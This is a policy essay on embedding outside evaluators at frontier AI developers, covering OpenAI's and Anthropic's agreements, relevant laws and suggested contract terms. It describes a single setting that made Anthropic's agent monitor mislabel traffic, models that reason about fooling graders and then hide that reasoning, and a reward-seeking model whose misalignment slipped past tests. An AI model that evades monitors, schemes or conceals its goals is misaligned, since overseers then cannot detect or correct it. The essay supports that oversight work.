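In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised an outside team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

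OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September with a promise of desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. OpenAI's formal announcement ten days later was vaguer. It named no partner, set no terms, and said only that evaluators might come into the offices for the most sensitive work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The same day, OpenAI published principles for assessors that give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

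Both companies had already hosted evaluators briefly. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing a checkpoint through an API would have had almost no chance of finding it.

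The second visit followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because they had questions about the data and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. This is a good argument for embedding evaluators, who can ask about gaps as soon as they notice them. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

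### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research argues that a scheming model can pass a test of its final checkpoint if two conditions hold. The model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing alarming while its developers can catch it. Its reasoning must also be so hard to interpret that researchers can't work out what it would have done in other situations. If either condition fails, a thorough tester should be able to find evidence of the scheming.

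Both conditions may hold at the end of training even if they didn't hold earlier. Halfway through, a model might write openly about fooling its graders, and later training could teach it to stop writing about this without removing the goal. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint sees no mention of the goal in the model's reasoning and can't tell whether training removed it or hid it. Access to the earlier checkpoint would at least let the evaluator know what to look for.

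In the o3 checkpoints, reasoning about graders in the log test almost disappeared between late training and release, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Charnock and colleagues add the case of Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although the checkpoint was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Standard tests can therefore miss a serious fault. Apollo's argument depends on whether an earlier checkpoint would have revealed the fault, which this example doesn't show.

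Apollo doesn't think checkpoints are enough, because they show how a model behaves in tests but not whether training repeatedly rewarded it for scheming. As a first step, Apollo suggests that the developer and evaluator find two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and that the developer share only the training data used between them. This limits how much the developer reveals, but the evaluator must see enough checkpoints to notice where the behaviour changed, which is impossible if the developer has shared only those from after the change.

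Developers already study their own training runs, but Apollo Research has the impression that they do so mainly to fix problems with ability and usability. A product team has no reason to look for a fault that doesn't show in the finished product. This point about incentives is fair, though Apollo has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Its other arguments are stronger because they don't assume that the model is scheming. Some of the worst risks arise while staff use a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the weights. Tests of a release checkpoint can't examine internal use, monitoring or procedures.

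### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

OpenAI makes the initial choice of which versions Apollo examines. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo will initially get "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Apollo will use them, with training data and monitoring records, to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried. The quoted terms don't give Apollo a full list to select from. In the example of Tern's 40 checkpoints, a developer that picks the ten for testing can leave out all four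 bad ones.

METR's terms are better on this point. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample "relevant checkpoints". Size is a fairly objective way to choose a run, and OpenAI can't easily turn a well-behaved small run into its largest. But someone still has to decide which checkpoints are relevant, and a fault in the second-largest run would be out of scope.

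Goodfire's researchers will look inside models during training and help debug them. Their main audience is OpenAI's staff, though they will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it should probably count as internal testing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most useful terms on refusals. From early December, Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that otherwise only OpenAI's staff can use. It can ask for more, but OpenAI can decline any request. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

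Other terms have the opposite effect. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, the committee would learn about it but the public wouldn't. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

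Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what was left out.

### Does this count as employee-level access?

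Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme. She says the assessors' scopes are very narrow and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages.

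These limits matter for selection because an evaluator can't request a checkpoint it has never heard of. An abandoned branch might not appear in any document prepared for outsiders, but the engineers who abandoned it probably discussed it on Slack or in person.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

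The lack of standards is a decent reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. Asking for other employees also helps only if the evaluator knows whom to ask for. Charnock and colleagues give better reasons for withholding Slack access. Internal channels mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated company strategy, and staff may move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they know outsiders are reading. A workable compromise might be for OpenAI's staff to search the relevant channels using terms the evaluator chooses.

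Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they don't meet Altman's pledge, and that seems right. OpenAI chose to host these groups, and Apollo, METR and Transluce will all see more than an ordinary external tester. Before the agreements were signed, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The reports from these pilots should make it easier to judge the evaluators' access, resources and influence.

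### What the law requires

A company can abandon a pledge whenever it wants. As of December 2026, European law goes furthest beyond voluntary pledges, but it still lets developers choose which model version is tested in most cases.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which the companies run themselves. The EU's code of practice, which they can sign to show that they comply, also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code exempts similarly safe models and companies that searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none.

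The code also calls for evaluators to have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. A signatory must explain why it chose its evaluator, or why it used none, in its report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. But the company still chooses the evaluator and the checkpoint, and it can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

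The AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, either when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No contract gives an evaluator comparable powers. These powers are designed for models on the European market, but it is unclear whether they cover a discarded checkpoint like Alder's April branch.

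American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, including how much they involved outside evaluators. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law gives outside evaluators the right to access a particular checkpoint.

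Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law. The auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework when it chose what to submit for testing, although that same company would have hired the auditor.

National testing institutes in the United States and Britain rely largely on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute was set up without legal power to demand access to a model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, lists CAISI, though it is a government body, with Apollo and METR among evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

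These agreements could at least name the events that trigger a test. UK AISI has suggested testing when a model in training outperforms the previous best model on general benchmarks, and again after significant changes such as new tools. The developer would then no longer choose when testing happens, as long as it reports these events.

### An experiment with factory auditors

Almost every arrangement so far lets the developer invite its own evaluator. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to commission a pollution audit every year, also chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

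The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The regulator's new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent teams revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

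Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Out of every 100 factories, 93 passed, but at least 52 of those should have failed, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory had not hired them, so it is hard to blame the false reports under the old system on a few dishonest audit firms. The factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

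Because the economists introduced the changes together, it is unclear how much of the effect came from random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements. Honest reports also had consequences, because the regulator could punish factories that broke the limits. There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, so the 80% figure can't be used to predict how much a similar reform would improve AI testing.

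Still, the experiment gives good reason to worry about evaluators whose income depends on the company they judge. Anthropic plans to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, at least $1 billion over five years to provide embedded evaluators. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Constantin, Anthropic itself wrote that the money should come from a common pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. A levy on large developers could create the pool.

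A common pool would do less for groups such as Transluce that already refuse payment. They need access to the developer's next model, and they could lose that access by being too critical. Guaranteed future access would protect them as guaranteed fees protected Gujarat's auditors.

Random assignment would be harder to copy because AI evaluators specialise, and a hacking expert can't take over a virology test. A regulator could draw at random from the qualified groups within each field, though some fields may have only two or three. Repeat measurements are easier to copy, since a second team could rerun a random tenth of the tests on the same stored checkpoint and compare the scores.

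These reforms would not change who picks the version to be tested. An auditor in Gujarat could go to the factory and measure what came out of the chimney, but an AI evaluator chosen at random and paid from a pool would report truthfully on whatever checkpoint the developer handed over, including a flattering one. Evaluators therefore also need the right to draw checkpoints from a registry.

### The costs of compulsion

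Security is the best argument against forcing developers to open their systems. Each outside group with a helpful-only version or deep access is another target for thieves. Charnock and colleagues point out that working on site can reduce this risk, because evaluators use the company's machines and needn't send credentials over the internet. But working on site also exposes evaluators to more secrets, including ones they overhear. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from American bank supervision, which makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

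There may also be too few evaluators to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum calls the field "relatively nascent", and embedding evaluators is slow. METR's pilot at Anthropic took three weeks of one person's time to examine part of one system. If a law suddenly required continuous teams at every large developer, those teams might have to come from the same groups that now test models before launch. The shortage could also push companies towards inexperienced firms that approve whatever they see. A requirement that grows over several years would give the field time to train people.

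Requiring tests of the final checkpoint can delay a launch, but a missed fault can also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily slowed model development and said that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

A loss of candour is the drawback that is hardest to measure. Some developers now disclose more than anyone could demand, as Anthropic did when it published Apollo's advice against deploying the early Claude Opus 4. Under a legal duty, lawyers would have more say, and a company might give evaluators only what the law lists and tell its staff to put less in writing. American courts can also force a company to hand over a consultant's findings, as one did with a report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

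But voluntary openness has a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that take part risk embarrassment and legal trouble, while those that refuse avoid both. Requiring all companies to be open would remove this disadvantage.

These drawbacks apply mainly to requiring developers to grant access, and hardly at all to requiring them to disclose refusals. A law could require each developer to state which versions outsiders tested, which requests it declined, and the general reason for each refusal. That would expose no weights, need no extra evaluators and cause no delays. It would probably be best to start with disclosure, and at first to limit compulsory access to a government body and to the most capable models.

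### Clauses to put in the contract

Until such a law exists, an evaluator can ask for most of the same protection in its contract. Transluce's and Apollo's terms show that a large developer will accept some of it. These clauses would close the main gaps:

1. **Choice of version.** The evaluator receives the release checkpoint and draws any others it wants from the developer's complete registry.
2. **Refusals.** If the developer declines a request for a version, a document or a conversation, it gives its reason in writing within five business days. The evaluator may publish the request, the refusal and a general description of the reason.
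3. **Existence of the test.** Either side may disclose at any time that the evaluation took place, with its purpose, dates and version numbers. This right survives if the developer withdraws.
4. **Timing.** Testing begins on dates or after events that the contract names. The developer may postpone it once, by no more than ten business days.
5. **Publication.** The evaluator controls the text. The developer has 15 business days to correct errors and request redactions for security, trade secrets, legal privilege or third-party confidentiality, but never because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluator marks every redaction and states whether it affects the conclusions.
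6. **Later changes.** The developer reports every change made between the tested version and the one in use. If a change meets the agreed threshold for a new test, the developer either allows the test or stops citing the old result.
7. **Independence.** Neither payment nor access to future models depends on the findings. The developer won't take legal action over testing done in good faith within the agreed scope.
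8. **Disputes.** The evaluator can take a disagreement directly to an independent committee of the developer's board and, if a serious risk remains, to the relevant regulator.
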